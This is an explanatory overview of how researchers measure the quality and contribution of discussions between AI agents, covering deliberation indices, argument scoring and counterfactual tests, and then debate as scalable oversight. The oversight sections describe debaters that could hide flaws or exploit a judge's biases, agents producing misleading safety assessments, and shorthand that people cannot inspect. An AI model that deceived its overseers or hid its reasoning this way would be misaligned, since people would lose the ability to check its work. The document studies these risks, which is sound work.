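To find out whether a discussion helped, researchers have to judge it separately from its result. Agents can reach a good result without a good discussion, for instance if one of them knew the answer from the start and talking changed nothing. A discussion can also be good without producing a result, for instance if two agents find that their data can't settle the question and drop a claim they had both believed.

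Fluency, agreement, changing one's mind for a reason, and contribution are easy to confuse. Fluency is how well the messages read, and agreement is how close the speakers' conclusions are at the end. A speaker changes its mind for a reason if it gives up a claim because someone has shown a problem with it, rather than because it is outnumbered. Contribution is how much the exchange changed the outcome. Two copies of a model may agree fluently because they agreed before they started. A speaker may also change its mind for a good reason when it would soon have found the same problem alone, in which case the exchange contributed very little.

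Some measures cover little more than fluency. *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds Using LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) marks each message for fluency, repetition, contradiction, relevance and diversity. These measures can detect a conversation that has broken down, but two competent models could pass them by restating common knowledge.

### Scoring speeches

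The best-known measure, the Discourse Quality Index, comes from political science. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published it in 2003 for use on parliamentary debates. Coders score each speech in seven categories. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) lists these as participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect for the groups a policy would help, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, and constructive politics. The index has no standard way of combining these into one score. It also leaves out clarifying questions, although a question such as "What do you mean by a plan?" may be the most useful message in a research discussion.

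In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be learned from such scores about discussion between AI agents. They gave agents the profiles of Korean citizens and put six agents in each discussion, three on each side of a policy question. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and answered a private survey before the discussion and after every round. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the messages of one model, GPT-6-sol, for justification, appeal to the common good, respect, and reciprocity (whether a message responds to a specific earlier point).

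By these scores, the discussions went well. The agents responded to each other more often as they went on, and 35% to 50% of them changed sides. Jang and colleagues then repeated the discussions as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier messages. With five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average split as in the discussions. The monologues scored slightly higher than the discussions for justification (2.15 out of 3, compared with 1.95) and no lower for common good or respect. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, while groups in which nearly half did scored 1.25. Apart from reciprocity, which doesn't apply to a monologue, the scores didn't show whether the agents had seen one another's messages.

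People also disagree about these scores. Two members of the team independently scored 105 of the messages. The table shows their agreement as weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Quality | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.19 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.27 |
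| Common good | 0.24 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.49 |
| Respect | 0.64 | 0.25–0.70 | 0.72 |
| Reciprocity | 0.28 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.80 |

The models agreed with each other more than the people did on every quality. This makes the models consistent but not necessarily right, since they may respond to the same surface features of the text. In their work on Israeli parliamentary committees, Shizgal and colleagues use agreement between models to test whether scoring rules are clear, and compare the scores with a separate measure to test whether they are valid. But that measure also comes from a language model, although people checked it.

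Okuhara and Ito (2025), in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, scored 60 discussions that they ran with Claude 3.5, giving the facilitator one of ten personalities. They found no significant difference in scores between the personalities and concluded that discussion quality was robust. But the index may just give similar scores to all well-mannered discussions.

### Whether a group reasons together

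Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure that ignores manners. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations about the topic and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, r_C is the correlation between their ratings and r_P the correlation between their rankings. The Deliberative Reason Index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r_C − r_P| over all pairs).

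Two people whose ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 and whose rankings of the policies correlate at 0.5 have a gap of 0.1, so they score 0.8. If their rankings instead correlate at −0.2, the gap is 0.8 and they score −0.6, because they largely agree on the considerations but not on the policies. Two people who disagree about nearly everything can still score 1 if they disagree about the policies exactly as much as about the considerations.

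Flechtner's agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies in groups of five. On AQuA, an automatic version of the Discourse Quality Index, they scored 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for a human deliberation. But their reasoning changed much less than it did in the human assemblies. When the instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, the agents' DRI rose by about 0.03, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, compared with 0.10 for the humans. The largest gain, 0.24, came on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On more ethical questions, such as how the Swedish city of Uppsala should treat begging, the DRI fell.

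Citizens' assemblies usually last for days, while the agents talked for only two rounds, so agents might do better with more time. A high DRI is also possible without any reasoning, since five copies that gave identical answers would score 1 before the discussion began. Flechtner therefore also measured how much the participants' answers differed, and at the start the agents' answers varied about a third as much as the humans' did. Giving the agents personas based on real participants made their answers vary more than the humans' did, but the DRI did not improve in these 60 discussions.

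### Arguments, proposals and variety

*Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Wachsmuth and colleagues organized research on argument quality under 15 notions of quality, including logical cogency, rhetorical effectiveness and dialectical reasonableness. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable and support its conclusion, effective if it persuades its audience, and dialectically reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue, for example by answering the objections that others would raise.

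Persuasion between agents can have little to do with logic. Jang and colleagues showed agents the same arguments against their current position under different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as coming from their own last message, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Since the arguments were the same, their logic alone can't explain the switches. An agent may treat a message labeled as its own as a statement of which side it is on.

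Researchers can also score what a discussion produces. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Brainstorming*, had two language models rate research proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. They added four criteria to capture the effects of collaboration: integration of different perspectives, strategic vision, methodological rigor and coherence of argument. Proposals from groups of agents scored about 0.45 points higher overall than those from one agent that revised its own ideas. Two graduate students compared 40 pairs of proposals without knowing which came from a group, and preferred the group's in 87.5% of comparisons.

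The students' preference suggests that the groups wrote better proposals, but it would isolate the effect of discussion only if the single agent had used as much computation as the whole group. The models' scores are harder to interpret. On a separate sample of 40 proposals, they differed from the students' scores by less than half a point on average, which could still be as large as the groups' lead. Random errors would mostly cancel over the 1,000 proposals in each condition, but a consistent bias toward the way groups write would not. One of the models gave the single agent's proposals an average of 7.83 for rigor, while people gave the top five on each topic only 6.86.

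Diversity scores can rank the same groups in the opposite order from the rubric. The rubric favored groups of experts from different fields, which had the narrowest range of ideas in the later study by Chen and colleagues. In that study, two simpler alternatives to the Vendi score, the average distance between proposals and their distance from the group's center, matched people's judgments of which set was more diverse in 81% and 82% of comparisons, slightly less often than the Vendi score did. Results also depend on whether researchers compare ideas within one discussion or across several. Ideas spread out as agents talked within one discussion, even though separate discussions of the same topic produced similar proposals. A set of random, useless ideas would also score highly for diversity.

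### What the discussion contributed

None of these scores shows what would have happened without the discussion. Its counterfactual contribution is

contribution = average outcome with the discussion − average outcome without it,

where both sides use the same models and the same amount of computation. The outcome may be accuracy, an expert's rating or the chance of finding a particular objection. The gain from collaboration instead compares a group with the best single-model method. A team of three different models may owe that gain to having three models, but this formula keeps all three on both sides.

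Jang and colleagues have already run one such test, the sealed monologue. They ran the monologues twice because two runs can differ by chance. With GPT-6-sol, the final number of agents on one side differed between discussion and monologue by 0.32 more than it differed between two monologues. So the agents did influence each other, mostly on the one question that really divided them, but the effects largely canceled out in the averages.

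Removing a speaker tests that speaker's contribution, but *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that the result depends on who else is present. Suppose two agents can solve a problem only together, because one has the data and the other knows the method. If either is removed, the other fails, so each seems to deserve all the credit. If both know the whole solution, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to deserve any. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. It gives each agent half the credit in both cases.

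Deleting an agent can also distort the test. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), later agents then read something they might rarely or never receive in a normal run, such as a blank instead of a report. The estimate is unbiased for an agent whose messages reach no other agent, but researchers are usually interested in agents whose messages are read. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more limited test that reruns only the agent that received the messages. This agent keeps its task, role and format instructions but loses everything the earlier agents wrote. The paper applies this test to 160 workflows in medicine, law, meeting summaries and numerical reasoning.

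Two further tests are proposals, though somebody may already have run them. Researchers could shuffle the turns of a transcript before giving it to a reader. If the reader learns as much as from the original order, the speakers were probably listing points rather than answering each other, although a list of independent points can still be useful. Researchers could also give the transcript, without its conclusion, to an instance that took no part in the discussion. If that instance solves the problem more often than it does with an equally long monologue, the discussion contains something useful to others.

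### An invented exchange

In this invented exchange, two agents discuss whether a new cycle lane has made a town safer for cyclists. The first claims it has, because accidents fell from 40 to 30 in a year. The second calls this a careless argument and points out that the number of cycle trips also fell, from 400,000 to 300,000. The first agent works out that there was one accident per 10,000 trips in both years. It withdraws its claim and says it doesn't know whether the lane helped.

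| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality | Low | The objection is rude, and nobody mentions the common good |
| Logical quality | High | The objection refutes the argument |
| Diversity | Low | There is one reason for the claim and one against it |
| Contribution | High | The first agent would probably have kept its claim |

On Jang and colleagues' scales, the three messages would average about 1.7 out of 3 for justification and 0.7 out of 2 for respect, both below the averages for their agents' discussions. The discussion's contribution depends on what the first agent knew. Suppose it had no figures for trips, and it drops the claim in nine out of ten runs with the discussion and one out of ten without it. The contribution is then 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. But if it already had the figures and would have compared the rates by itself in eight out of ten runs, the contribution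 is only 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1. Most of the benefit in the first case therefore came from passing on the trip figures, and very little from arguing about them.

### Hard cases

An eloquent conversation may contain no claims to assess. Two instances of Claude praising cosmic unity can score well for respect and reciprocity, because every message responds warmly to the last. A simple check is to look for a claim that someone could deny and a reason to accept or reject it. Flechtner's transcripts would pass but have a milder version of the problem, because the agents wrote elaborate policy frameworks together and rarely defended incompatible positions.

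Agreement by copying is harder to detect, because an agent that copies an answer can easily write a reason for it afterward. To test for this, researchers could show some agents only the other side's answer and other agents only its reasons. If just as many agents switch after seeing only the answer, the reasons probably don't matter. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that agents that opened by arguing for a position rarely changed sides later, but that a single line telling them which side they supported had about the same effect.

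Agents may also use shorthand that people can't read. Chess notation looks meaningless to outsiders, but a player can recover every move from it. The symbols at the end of some Claude conversations look just as strange. Ko and Geiping describe that ending as extreme compression of vocabulary, but a small vocabulary may also mean that there is little left to express. One could have a fresh instance translate the shorthand into plain language and see whether another can continue the work from the translation. If an instance can continue only from the original messages, they contain something that people can't inspect, though people could still check a finished proof.

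### Debate before a judge

People may have to judge discussions between AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that rewarding systems for winning would make them honest. In multi-agent debate, by contrast, the agents revise their own answers and usually have no judge.

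The proposal uses an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose someone claims that the first player can force a win in a game with 20 turns and 30 possible moves at each turn. The game can be played in 30²⁰ (about 3.5 × 10²⁹) ways, far too many for a judge to check. Two expert debaters can instead play one game. If the claim is true, the debater defending it always has a winning reply, so the judge only has to look at the final position.

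According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. The number of steps such a judge takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way and unlimited time. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes at the end. In a debate held in ordinary language, a debater could make a long argument with a flaw that neither its opponent nor the judge can find, or exploit the judge's biases.

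A judge who reads a debate is in much the same position as a fresh solver. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, but researchers had told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this disadvantage by letting every speaker choose its own position.

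In their experiment, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Speakers | Judge | Change |
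|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the judges benefited from an independent second opinion rather than from the speakers' replies to each other. Rebuttals might still be useful for training models, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

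Speakers can also help a judge by cooperating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The stronger judges may have learned something from the conflict in the debates that the weakest one couldn't follow.

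Debate may help people more reliably than it helps models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterward. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

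Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

### Questions without a known answer

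These experiments used questions with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the judges had improved. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and which people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what to measure to tell whether an AI system is safe. They warn that research agents could produce convincing but misleading safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone. Debate would not solve this if the judge had the same blind spots as everyone else.

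Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks philosophical reasoning is especially hard to judge. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. A judge therefore can't check whether the speakers followed such a method. Dai also argues that people understand much better why science works than why philosophy does, so a way of training AI that succeeds in science may fail in philosophy. People might then accept bad arguments from very persuasive systems.

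One critic replies that the problem isn't specific to philosophy, because AI systems could also propose economic policies that look good but are harmful. Dai answers that people can probably recover from a bad policy but might lock in mistaken values permanently. Another critic suspects that Dai overestimates the difficulty by treating people who reason in incompatible ways as if they were uncertain about a single right answer. If people do reason in incompatible ways, a good discussion can at most show them where they differ.

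The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. He expects AI to be most useful for safety research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and wants to use a large amount of that research to help automate conceptual safety research. In a reply in the essay's LessWrong comments, a commenter who appears to be Carlsmith acknowledges that ordinary science also requires conceptual thinking, for instance to decide which of two measurements is better. But scientists get feedback from experiments, and the commenter thinks people have a better record of evaluating science than philosophy or futurism.

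Carlsmith's plan depends on progress in checkable research helping with the rest, and Dai gives reasons to doubt that it will. The best evidence would come from questions whose answers researchers know but the judges don't. Carro and colleagues tested something similar by asking people about a related claim after each debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the rise was not statistically significant. A benefit that is hard to detect even on closely related factual questions can't be assumed to extend to philosophy.

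Researchers can measure whether a discussion produces a useful distinction even when the question has no known answer. Suppose agents argue about whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person, and one notices that the others use "same" both for having the same memories and for being the same living body. The discussion's contribution is the share of discussions that produce this distinction minus the share of separate runs that produce it with equal computation. Philosophers drew this distinction long ago, so a model working alone would probably find it too, and the contribution would be close to zero. A distinction that appeared only in the discussions would be worth a philosopher's time, even if the agents never settled the question.
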